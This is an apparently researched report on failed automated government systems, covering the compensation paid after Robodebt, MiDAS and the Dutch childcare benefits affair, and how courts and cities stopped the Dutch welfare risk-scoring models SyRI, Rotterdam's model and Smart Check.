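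Before the change, a family usually had its own caseworker in a county office. Afterwards, people applied online or through a call centre, sent their documents to a central scanning facility, and dealt with whichever worker the software assigned to the next task. If a document went missing, the system could record a "failure to cooperate", and the person lost their benefits. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that the state denied about a million applications in three years.

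Indiana's new welfare system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled IBM's contract in October 2009. The state replaced the system with a hybrid that restored local caseworkers and face-to-face meetings but kept the online applications, call centres and scanned files. Officials introduced the hybrid across the state, region by region, over about two years from early 2010.

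Indiana had several advantages over a government that had actually dismissed its caseworkers. The system had run for only two years. A third of the counties had never switched, so staff there still worked the old way. The state also kept ACS on under a direct contract, and with it the expertise of many caseworkers who had moved to the company. Even so, the state did not return to its 2006 arrangement, and it spent most of the next decade in court with IBM over who owed whom money.

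### Denmark: no earlier system to return to

Denmark gave up its earlier way of collecting public debts long before its software failed. Until 2005, municipalities collected many of these debts, such as unpaid childcare fees. The government then moved this work to a single national tax agency, SKAT, which was to automate it with a system called EFI. SKAT cut staff because it expected savings from automation. But EFI did not start until September 2013, so for years the agency had neither the old collectors nor the new system.

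In September 2015 the tax minister shut EFI down after government lawyers found that it had been collecting debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to enforce. Municipalities had stopped collecting debts a decade earlier and no longer had departments that could take the work back. Their former collection staff had retired, changed jobs or spent years in a different organisation.

SKAT resumed some collection by hand, but it often could not tell from its records whether a debt was still valid. An experienced collector could check one person's file, but not millions of claims, each with its own history of payments and deadlines, from hundreds of public bodies. Unpaid public debt rose above 100 billion kroner in the following years, though much of this was interest or money nobody could have recovered. The government hired more staff and created a separate debt agency in 2018, while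 building another automated system to replace EFI.

Manual collection was therefore at a disadvantage when Denmark chose between people and software in 2015. It would have required an organisation that no longer existed, and staff would have had to work from records that EFI had made less reliable.

### Was expertise or money the constraint?

A lack of money did not hold back the Dutch recovery in 2025, since the ministry returned part of that year's budget unspent. It expected the UHT to need about €270 million in 2026 for its remaining schemes, objections and its own wind-down. When members of parliament asked why the committee advising on objections did not expand, the government replied that capacity was not the only problem. It first wanted to prevent new objections and improve the transfer of files. The table above gives some support to this caution, because the UHT had already had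 a year in which many more staff finished slightly fewer assessments.

In Australia, processing new claims depended first on money. The backlog fell within months once the government paid for recruits, and training determined how soon they were useful. Sorting the Robodebt cases required people who already understood the files. The agency was fortunate to have kept them, because a larger budget could not have produced 750 such people in the weeks after the halt. Michigan's difficulty was partly that its funding followed the number of claims. Such funding encourages an agency to let experienced staff go in quiet years, and the agency cannot get them back in the first weeks of a crisis.

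For Denmark, neither explanation is enough. More money could pay for collectors, but they still needed to know which debts were valid.

Keeping expertise can cost much less than rebuilding it. The royal commission proposed that Services Australia consult frontline staff when designing programmes, require senior executives to spend time in frontline jobs, and consider setting up an internal college to train employees in the work they do. These measures would help the agency keep some people who could recognise a wrong decision and explain to a new recruit why it was wrong, but they would not provide enough officers to replace a large automated system.

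## What compensation was paid, and who was left out?

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. About a fifth of that is compensation for harm. Most of the rest is money the government took unlawfully and later refunded, or debts it stopped claiming.

Totals like this one can combine refunds, cancelled debts, interest and damages. Suppose a government unlawfully claims A$3,000 from a woman and collects A$2,000 of it. Repaying the A$2,000 is a refund, and dropping the other A$1,000 cancels a debt. Interest compensates her for the time she went without the A$2,000. Damages compensate her for harm that followed, such as being evicted because she could not afford the rent.

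### Australia's first settlement

The Federal Court approved the first Robodebt class action settlement in June 2021. It became known as a A$1.8 billion settlement, though about A$1.76 billion of that was the unlawful debts themselves. The government had collected some A$751 million of these debts and had already promised in May 2020 to refund that money. People had never paid the other A$1.01 billion or so. The settlement added A$112 million, which reached class members in 2022.

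| Part of the A$2.4 billion | A$ million | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money repaid | about 751 | Refund |
| Debts dropped | about 1,012 | Cancelled debt |
| First settlement, paid in 2022 | 112 | Mainly interest |
| Second settlement, compensation | 475 | Damages |
| Second settlement, legal and administration costs | up to 73.5 | Costs |

In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, describes the earlier compensation as interest and repayments of wrongly raised debts. Nobody received anything in 2022 for a lost home or an illness. Interest on small debts also comes to little. At 4 per cent a year, a person who went without A$2,000 for two years would get A$160. According to Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter less than A$50.

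People who had never paid anything towards their debts got no payment in 2022, because they had not lost any interest on repayments. People also got nothing if staff had recalculated their debt from better evidence and the new figure was at least as much as they had paid.

The A$2.4 billion leaves out the government's own spending. Field lists A$971 million in costs across government agencies and A$30 million for the royal commission. Together with the two settlements, but excluding refunds and cancelled debts, these costs total about A$1.66 billion, roughly what the government had hoped to save through the whole 2015 package that included Robodebt.

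### The Knox appeal

In 2024 Nathan Knox and David Mandell asked the Federal Court for extra time to appeal against its 2021 approval of the settlement. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, they argued that the settlement was unfair in light of important evidence the royal commission had later obtained. Class members and their lawyers had not seen this evidence because it was not relevant to the original claims against the government, which were unjust enrichment (keeping money it had no right to) and negligence. Knox and Mandell wanted the court to set the settlement aside so that people could bring new claims.

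The court never ruled on the appeal, although press reports call it successful. The government settled for A$548.5 million without admitting liability, and Justice Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The settlement includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

Claimants may not receive all of the A$475 million. Omni Bridgeway, a company that helped finance the appeal, planned to ask the court for A$71.25 million of it. If the court granted this in full, along with A$200,000 for the eight people who brought the two cases, A$403.55 million would be left, an average of about A$3,200 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants.

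Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had received money in 2022, without proof of further loss. People with averaged debts who had received nothing in 2022 could get A$350 to A$1,000, but only with evidence that the debt had caused further loss.

An individual assessment can cover financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience, and up to A$50,000 for physical or psychiatric injury. Injury claims require supporting material from a medical practitioner. Because the fund is fixed, people with large claims may receive less than their claims are worth. If 100,000 people took the highest fixed payment, the other 25,000 would share about A$229 million, or roughly A$9,100 each.

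The rules still favour people who ignored the original letters. In the earlier example, two people had each been overpaid by A$1,000. The one who did not respond got a full refund and now qualifies for the higher fixed payment without proving any loss. The one who sent in her payslips got no refund and must prove a loss to get even the lower payment.

### Who cannot claim in Australia

People whose debts were not calculated by averaging cannot claim, even if they received the same letters and had to find years-old payslips. They are excluded because the legal case concerned debts that the government had no right to raise. But the settlement still binds them, although it gives them no compensation for the distress and effort of answering the letters.

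The settlement also binds class members who did not register in time. Registration closed on 6 March 2026, with late applications accepted until 15 May. SBS estimates that Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, more than three times the number of registered claimants. If all of them had shared the fund, the average payment would have been about A$900, so registered claimants gained because others did not register. Services Australia sent notices by post, email, text message or myGov, but some people who had left the benefits system years earlier may never have seen the notices.

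Relatives and others close to a person who died can claim in their own right for the first time. They must show that the debt materially contributed to the death, and that the death materially contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own. They also had to register, and they can use only the individual assessment.

### When will the Australian payments arrive?

As of 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* had not announced any payments. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government halted Robodebt.

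In September 2026 the government was preparing a bill to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Services Australia now tells recipients that they will not pay tax on the money or have to report it as income. They must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets, so saving a large payment could reduce a person's benefit.

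### Michigan: a deadline that few could have met

Michigan's US$20 million settlement is separate from the US$20.8 million in refunds that followed its re-review of fraud findings. The settlement came from the state class action that Grant Bauserman and others brought in September 2015. Two Michigan Supreme Court rulings determined who could benefit and what they could claim.

Michigan law gave people six months to bring a claim like Bauserman's against the state. In April 2019 the court ruled that the lawsuit was in time only for people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the filing. The ruling let the case continue but excluded most people who had lost money in the system's first year and a half.

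Few of them could have met the deadline. In May 2014, the state began collecting from Kristen Mendyk, the claimant whose notices went to her old address. For her to join this class, someone would have had to sue by that November, five months before the first federal case over MiDAS.

The agency initially estimated that the system's automatic fraud findings affected more than 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible for the settlement and 3,206 of them filed claims. The deadline does not explain the whole drop from 40,000, because the agency never collected anything from many of the people it accused.

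According to the State of Michigan, the court held in July 2022 that the plaintiffs could seek money damages for a violation of the state constitution. Without damages, they might have recovered little more than what the state had taken from them. The legislature set aside US$20 million in September, and the parties announced their settlement in October.

By the time a judge gave final approval in January 2024, interest had raised the fund to nearly US$21 million. Lawyers' fees were an estimated US$6.6 million, and after other costs about US$13.2 million was left for claimants. About US$5 million of this compensated claimants for economic losses, and every claimant received a supplement of US$1,139. Another 969 awards, averaging US$4,131, went to claimants who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction.

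The judge, Douglas Shapiro, called this "a 100 percent settlement or better", and one of the lawyers said that everyone eligible would receive more than the state had seized from them. That fairly describes the awards to people who claimed, but 4,999 eligible people did not claim, and US$4,131 is far less than the cost of losing a home.

Nakeya Brown travelled from Florida to object at the hearing. The state had first taken her tax refund in April 2015, so she met the deadline. But an administrative judge had earlier ruled that she was ineligible for unemployment benefit because, the judge found, she had left her job voluntarily, which she denied. Shapiro told her that he had no authority to change that finding, and she received nothing.

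### The Netherlands: €30,000 or more

The Dutch government pays recognised victims at least €30,000, whatever they lost. The UHT first refunds the allowance that the parent wrongly lost and adds 25 per cent for material damage. It also adds €500 for every half-year from the first bad news about the allowance until the assessment decision. If the total is below €30,000, the UHT makes up the difference.

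Suppose the mother in the earlier example, who had to repay €10,000, waited ten years between the first letter and her assessment. Leaving aside interest and other small items, the formula gives her:

€10,000 + €2,500 + (20 × €500) = €22,500

The UHT would add €7,500 to reach the €30,000 minimum. A parent who lost only €2,000 over the same ten years would also get €30,000, although the formula gives €12,500. For a ten-year period, the formula gives more than the minimum only if the parent lost more than €16,000. Each additional year of waiting for the assessment adds €1,000 to the formula amount, but a parent whose amount is still below the minimum gets the same €30,000.

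Compensation after assessment averaged about €40,400 by the end of 2025. Most victims received no more than the minimum, while 1,864 received over €90,000.

Parents who lost more than the formula covers can claim compensation for the additional damage. By March 2026, SGH, the foundation where parents tell their story, had reached more than 1,700 agreements, which the government told the Tweede Kamer averaged over €76,000. That average excludes any amount already added to raise a parent's payment to the €30,000 minimum, because it is deducted from the award. The €7,500 added to the mother's payment would therefore reduce a later award for a lost job or home. The average may change, since most claimants are still waiting.

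### Where the €6.9 billion went

The Dutch government had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery by the end of 2025. The following payments can be identified from its published figures, though some amounts are calculated here from averages.

| Payment by the end of 2025 | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Basic compensation for parents | €1.7 billion |
| Debts to public bodies cancelled | €1.06 billion |
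| Payments to 115,368 children | €0.8 billion |
| Private debts paid off or reimbursed | €221 million |
| Additional damage through SGH | over €100 million |
| Payments to 5,261 former partners | €53 million |
| Penalties for late decisions | €59 million |

These items come to about €4 billion. Most of the rest paid for staff and other running costs, support from local councils, and damages awarded through other routes. The penalties make up less than 1 per cent of the total and cost much less than the delays they were meant to prevent, which kept thousands of officials at work for longer.

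Debt cancellation helped Dutch parents more than it helped people with Robodebts. Australia dropped claims it had no right to make. The Netherlands cancelled recognised victims' pre-2021 debts to public bodies, including valid ones unrelated to childcare allowance, so that parents would not have to spend their compensation on old debts. It also paid off overdue private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each.

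The government has set aside €11.6 billion for the whole recovery, including the €6.9 billion already spent. It handed back about €0.3 billion that it had not used in 2025, but expects to need the money later. Of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards, about 55 per cent is for additional damage and 20 per cent for other payments and support, including penalties. At SGH's average award, the damage budget would pay for about 31,000 awards, and the ministry expects around 26,000 claims from parents.

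The remaining quarter, roughly €1.1 billion, is for running costs. The BAC, the committee that advises on objections, needed almost €30 million for 2026. If it handles as many objections as it did in 2025, each will cost about €14,000, nearly half the minimum payment to a victim.

The UHT also owes statutory interest on most payments made after an assessment because it took so long to decide. It began paying this interest on a small scale in August 2025, and €60 million in planned payments were delayed into 2026.

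### Too generous, or not generous enough?

A Dutch parent who wrongly lost €2,000 could receive €30,000, while an Australian who was wrongly made to repay A$2,000 got that money back with perhaps A$160 in interest and, years later, a fixed payment of up to A$1,750. Differences in harm explain part of this gap. The average Robodebt was less than A$3,500, while Dutch parents could lose a whole year's allowance at once and have to pay for childcare themselves. But they cannot explain why the Dutch payment was the same for a loss of €2,000 as for one of €16,000.

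The Dutch cabinet chose the €30,000 payment in December 2020, before it knew how many people would qualify, and then had to pay everyone who did, so victims do not have to compete for the same money. Australia negotiated a fixed sum with lawyers, which limits the cost to taxpayers but means that each additional claimant reduces what is available for the others.

The Dutch minimum payment of €30,000 is defensible because being treated as a fraudster can damage a person's health or marriage whether the demand is for €2,000 or €20,000, and a flat payment spares victims from proving that damage. It should also have been quick to pay. But it gave people with small losses, or none, a strong reason to apply, and the UHT had to examine their cases with the same staff.

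Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports *NRC*'s disputed claim that at least 20,000 parents were wrongly compensated. The figure came from seven people closely involved in the assessments. Internal emails and memos showed that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings, and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims. If the figure is right, the government spent at least €600 million on these parents. It does not plan to ask for the money back, and the parents can still claim compensation for additional damage.

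### Who fell outside the Dutch schemes

Parents had to apply by the end of 2023, unless they had a good excuse for being late. By the end of 2025 the UHT had received 705 objections about late applications. Parents who took the €30,000 and skipped the integral assessment can't claim additional damage, because such a claim requires one.

There is a narrower scheme for people harmed through rent, healthcare or other child benefits. It mainly covers those whom the tax office wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence and then refused a repayment plan. About 4,800 of them had received a payment by the end of 2025.

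The government also declined to pay off informal debts, such as loans from relatives. Officials said they often could not separate the overdue part of such a loan from the rest. Parents could have the state pay their arrears to a bank, but a mother who had borrowed from her sister to pay the tax office had to seek that money through her own compensation.

Former partners of victims receive a flat €10,000. The government told the Tweede Kamer that it was still working out how former partners could claim compensation for additional damage. Bereaved relatives could use only the CWS, the committee that would have needed 10 to 20 years to clear its queue.

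Children receive up to €10,000 depending on their age, and about €7,000 on average. They can't use the damage schemes themselves, because the ministry treats a parent's compensation as covering the whole family. For example, if a daughter took out a student loan because her mother had lost her income, she depends on her mother to claim for that income and to share the money to help repay the loan.

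Some families have gone to the civil courts instead. A court in Almelo ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, who have since been seeking compensation for their actual losses. In September 2026 an independent investigation found that the affair had psychologically harmed them and their children, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). Their lawyer said nobody had established this link in a civil case before.

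Two months later, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, who had brought the case themselves. On 3 December, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The UHT has recognised 122,715 children of victims. If other courts follow the ruling, some of these children could seek damages for themselves, which the €11.6 billion budget does not appear to cover.

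## How did courts and cities halt Dutch welfare risk scoring?

Three Dutch risk-scoring systems left authorities far less to correct than the childcare benefits affair did. In February 2020 a court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021 after auditors criticised it, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot in 2023. All three systems flagged people for investigation, and officials then decided whether those people had broken the rules.

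### SyRI: many databases, one list of suspects

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let public bodies pool their records to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. It grew out of earlier data-matching projects. One, launched in 2005, compared the water use of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their declared living arrangements, since someone who uses almost no water may be living elsewhere. SyRI gained a specific legal basis in 2014.

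*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court judgment that ended SyRI, describes how the system worked. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They sent their files to a data agency, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and compared the combined records with a risk model. The agency decoded only the records the model marked as suspicious. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked these for false alarms and issued a "risk report" on each person or company they thought worth investigating. The report stayed in a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

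The government told the court that the model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and excluded anyone below a cut-off. For example, it might have given six points for claiming welfare as a single adult but healthcare allowance as half of a couple, and five for a sudden jump in savings. With a cut-off of ten, neither sign would be enough alone, but a person with both would become a potential hit.

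The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including debts, education, property and health insurance. A project could cover every home in an area. The city of Rotterdam announced in *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) that it would combine the data of all households in two neighbourhoods.

SyRI produced little despite all this data. The government started only five projects after 2014. The one in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam, generated 137 risk reports, which led to a list of 41 addresses, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018), a set of government answers to the lower house. The junior social affairs minister, Tamara van Ark, said in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020) that as far as she could trace, nobody had investigated any of them. According to a draft project report, most of the information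 was out of date or already known to the agencies. Investigators in Capelle did examine 113 other files, which the agencies had selected together without SyRI, and found no violation in 62.

### What the court decided, and why secrecy mattered

A coalition of civil rights groups, later joined by the trade union FNV, took the state to court in 2018. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim the article lists, such as the country's economic wellbeing. The interference must also be proportionate to that aim.

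The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need. They also rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI was unnecessary because its projects had yielded nothing, since Article 8 does not require a government to prove in advance that a measure will work.

The government lost on proportionality, largely because it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. It argued that fraudsters would adapt if they knew what the system looked for. It also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system. The court said it could not check this, but assumed for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not then using deep learning.

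Secrecy also made the other safeguards hard to assess. People could not easily contest a risk report without knowing what had produced it, and they might not know it existed. Human analysts checked the hits, but how they made their final selection was secret too. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges said this need not be unlawful in itself, but that using risk profiles on such large amounts of data created a risk of bias linked to income or immigrant background. The court found that nobody outside government could tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were good enough, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

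The other main defect was that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data was necessary, but nobody had to judge whether combining all the files was justified. The court said it was hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. State Secretary van Ark wrote to the lower house that April that no SyRI projects were running and that no new requests had arrived for some time (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). She said one reason to accept the ruling was that SyRI had not proved itself.

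### What the court did not forbid

The court said risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. Earlier Dutch rulings had allowed agencies to match limited sets of data using objectively justified profiles, and the court distinguished SyRI from those cases without questioning them. It did not decide whether SyRI broke the European ban on certain fully automated decisions.

The court left in force Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange data to fight benefit fraud without using SyRI. Agencies had been running joint neighbourhood investigations since 2003 under the LSI (Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams, the national steering group for intervention teams), and van Ark wrote in her letter that the investigations should continue.

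One of them, in the Utrecht district of Overvecht, began two months before the judgment and ran until March 2022. City researchers van Lieshout and Linssen (2022) describe the method in *LSI-Overvecht*. Each agency picked puzzling addresses from its own files and uploaded them to a shared system. An analyst looked for addresses that appeared on more than one list. Officials then met, added what else they knew about those addresses and decided whether to make a home visit.

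In *The Algorithm Addiction*, the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports called this a slightly adapted SyRI and found that agencies had used similar methods in dozens of poorer neighbourhoods. The journalists obtained lists of risk indicators that included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. They also confirmed that the benefits authority had used the risk model from the childcare affair to suggest addresses.

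In Overvecht, unlike under SyRI, the agencies at first combined only addresses, and officials compared the rest of the information in meetings. But a resident whose address appeared on the list could not see why either agency had chosen her, much like a person with a SyRI risk report. The agencies were not defying the court's order, because it had left Section 64 in place, but they kept much of what the claimants had objected to.

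After the Lighthouse report, the government commissioned outside reviews of the LSI. In November 2024, four years and nine months after the judgment, the social affairs minister summarised a review of its privacy and discrimination safeguards in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024). The reviewers found that the agencies did not know enough about how their partners selected data and could not monitor whether particular groups appeared too often among the suspects. The minister wrote that no neighbourhood projects were running and that the LSI would start none while it was acting on the recommendations.

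### The data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI"

While the SyRI case was ending, parliament was considering a broader law on data sharing, the WGS (Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden, or Data Processing by Partnerships Act). The lower house passed it on 17 December 2020, the day the parliamentary committee published its findings on the childcare affair. Privacy First, one of the claimants in the SyRI case, says the groups that won the case called the law "Super SyRI".

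In *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), a letter asking the upper house to reject the bill, the SyRI coalition noted that private companies could take part as well as public bodies, and that partners could share suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, whereas SyRI had compared factual records held by public bodies. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the data protection authority, also said the bill went further than SyRI, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021), the legal scholars Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken considered the proposal arguably more invasive than SyRI.

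The government amended the bill during the three and a half years it spent in the upper house. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1* reports that the Council of State concluded that the changes largely met its objections. The upper house approved the bill on 18 June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

The act covers four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and people with complex problems involving both crime and care, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It does not revive SyRI's neighbourhood searches for benefit fraud, so "successor" fairly describes how it pools data but not what the partnerships use the data for. Computable reported that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which addresses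 one of the court's complaints.

### Rotterdam: ranking everyone on welfare

The SyRI ruling led other public bodies to re-examine their systems. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the national employment agency began a review and that many local councils questioned the legality of comparable systems. Rotterdam had been ranking its welfare recipients with a machine-learning model since 2017.

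The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate, according to a *WIRED* article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Its developers had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including address, mental health history and hobbies.

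According to *Rotterdam risk scores*, the model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is over 40 and, if so, whether she has children. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of those before it, and adds up their results. The effect of one answer can depend on all the others, so an official can't simply look up how much being a woman or having a child adds to a score.

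In April 2021 the city's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The office found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. The city suspended the model that year and continued investigating recipients without it. Officials later said that they had tried to improve the model but could not rule out bias completely.

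The auditors had identified a risk of bias, and Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* measured it two years later. The city had given the journalists the model under freedom-of-information law and, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), had also sent them the training data by accident. The journalists could therefore run the model themselves.

The journalists created hypothetical welfare recipients and changed their characteristics while keeping everything else the same. If a score rises when only the recorded sex changes from male to female, a difference in behaviour cannot explain it. Scores were higher for women, parents, young people, people who did not speak fluent Dutch and people who had struggled to find work. The Rainforest Journalism Fund version of the findings calls this discrimination by ethnicity and gender. Ethnicity was not an input, but language skills can stand in for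 it.

A small difference in scores can determine whether someone near the cut-off is investigated. If the city investigated the top-scoring tenth, 3,000 people would be on the list, and a slightly higher score for poor Dutch language skills would put some people on it in place of others.

The reconstruction also showed that some of the data meant very little. Caseworkers could comment on matters such as a recipient's appearance, but the conversion to numbers kept only whether a comment existed, so a positive comment counted the same as a negative one.

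The test shows how the model treated otherwise identical people. It does not show how many more women or migrants the city investigated as a result, because officials did not have to follow the scores and also found cases in other ways. Measuring that would require the city's records of why it opened each investigation.

### Amsterdam: an attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures and set out to avoid them. The city wanted a model that was neither secret nor biased, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*. The model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications, not existing recipients. Lighthouse Reports explains that staff normally screened each application for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, and that the city designed the model to reproduce that first screening. Investigators would still decide how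 to handle flagged applications.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, sex and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which also combines many small trees but largely keeps the contribution of each characteristic separate, so staff could see which facts had raised a score. The city completed privacy, human rights and ethics assessments, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the national government's public Algorithm Register.

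Before using the model on real applications, the city tested it and found that it wrongly flagged some groups more than others, even though it was not given anyone's nationality or sex. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* names the affected groups as migrants and men. In response, developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which investigators had found something wrong with an application from a person of non-Western background, and more weight to such cases among other applicants. On the old data, this largely removed the difference by nationality.

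The city then ran the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications in a three-month trial in 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants have done nothing wrong. The first model flags 100 of the Dutch applicants and 150 of the non-Dutch. Reweighting brings both figures to 120 on the training data. But if new Dutch applicants have moved house more often than the earlier ones, and the model gives people with several past addresses a higher risk score, it might flag 140 of them and only 110 of the non-Dutch applicants. Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates among new applicants.

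The model also flagged more applications than staff did and was no better at finding those with real problems. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, so although it could have reweighted the data again, it had little reason to continue. It stopped using Smart Check, and the register lists September 2023 as the end date.

Amsterdam estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. The larger figure is approximate because city staff did much of the work alongside their other duties.

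The city's council of welfare clients had opposed Smart Check from early on, and technical improvements did not change its view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* similarly reports that offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI.

After the trial ended, the city returned to screening by staff, which its testing had also found to be biased. The first model's errors also suggest staff bias, since it had learned from cases that people had selected and investigated. But past cases can't fully measure this bias, because investigators rarely checked the applications that staff had let through. If staff trusted one group too much, the errors they missed in that group's applications would not appear in the data.

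Rejecting a biased model is therefore not enough to make welfare checks fair. The trial gave Amsterdam a way to compare staff decisions across groups, which the city could keep using without the software. Critics of Smart Check also argued that the city should not treat people asking for help as suspects, an objection that equal error rates would not have resolved.

### Why these systems were cheaper to stop than Robodebt

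| System | Known scale | What remained after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Five projects after 2014 | Risk reports that expired within two years |
| Rotterdam model | About 30,000 people scored | Investigations, and any benefit cuts or repayment demands that followed |
| Smart Check | About 1,600 applications in the trial | Investigations of flagged applications |
| Robodebt | 525,648 averaged debts | Debts, repayments and recovery action |

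Rotterdam only had to stop consulting a list, because a risk score has no effect once officials stop using it. Robodebt's debts had no lawful basis, but they stayed on the agency's books until the government cancelled them. Australia had to find each debt calculated by averaging income, change the decision and refund the money. The court that ended SyRI ordered the Dutch state to pay the winning side €3,250.51 in legal costs.

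How much the systems were used also mattered. SyRI was nearly dormant by the time of the judgment, and Amsterdam tested its model on a limited number of applications before relying on it. In all three cases officials still knew how to choose whom to investigate, so the agencies did not need to hire a new workforce. Rotterdam had used its model for about four years. If the model had issued debts automatically during that time, suspending it would have left much more work to do.

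These differences concern the amount of work a government had to do, which can be small even when the harm is large. Suspending Rotterdam's model did not reverse the effects of investigations that officials had already opened using its scores. According to Lighthouse Reports, some recipients had to produce bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and, for some, the loss of all their benefits.

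### Did anyone trace the people wrongly investigated?

None of the three halts is known to have led to a programme to trace and compensate people whom a system had wrongly selected. The SyRI judgment did not require one. The claimants had not sought damages, and the court rejected their request for the destruction of all data collected for SyRI as too general. Van Ark's letter accepting the ruling did not mention the people named in risk reports. In Capelle there was apparently nobody to compensate for an investigation, although the system had processed residents' data under unlawful rules.

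Rotterdam would have had more people to look for, but it would first have had to define who had been wronged. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men receive welfare, and one in ten in each group has been overpaid by mistake. If a biased score leads officials to check 300 women and 100 men, they will find about 30 overpayments among the women and 10 among the men. All 40 debts may be correct, but officials will have investigated three times as many women as men, and about 270 of those women had not been overpaid.

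A government could refund all the women, as DUO did for the students its discriminatory profile had selected, including some who had broken the rules. Or it could compensate only the women found to have done nothing wrong. They have the clearest complaint but often no decision to appeal, because an investigation that finds nothing may end without a formal decision. They may also not know that a score contributed to the visit.

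Privacy rules can make tracing even harder. The law required agencies to destroy SyRI data within set periods, which protected residents from long-term surveillance. The data agency destroyed some of the Capelle and Eindhoven files almost a year and a half late. After the Capelle data had been destroyed, van Ark told parliament that it was no longer possible to reconstruct the whole procedure. By then, a resident who wanted to know why SyRI had singled her out would have had no file to request.

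## What keeps running when a system loses only its power to decide?

Rotterdam could stop using its risk scores without interrupting anyone's benefits. When the same software also pays benefits, a government usually stops it from making the disputed decision and leaves its other functions running. How much this changes depends on which step in the process the government turns off.

MiDAS had seven layers: a data feed of employers' wage reports, a rule for matching them with claimants' reports, a flag for each mismatch, a queue of cases, a decision, a letter and collection. If a government removes only the system's power to decide, an official receives the same flags, produced by the same rule from the same data.

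The table includes a fourth system, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which penalises jobseekers on benefits who miss appointments or other requirements.

| System | What the government cut | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
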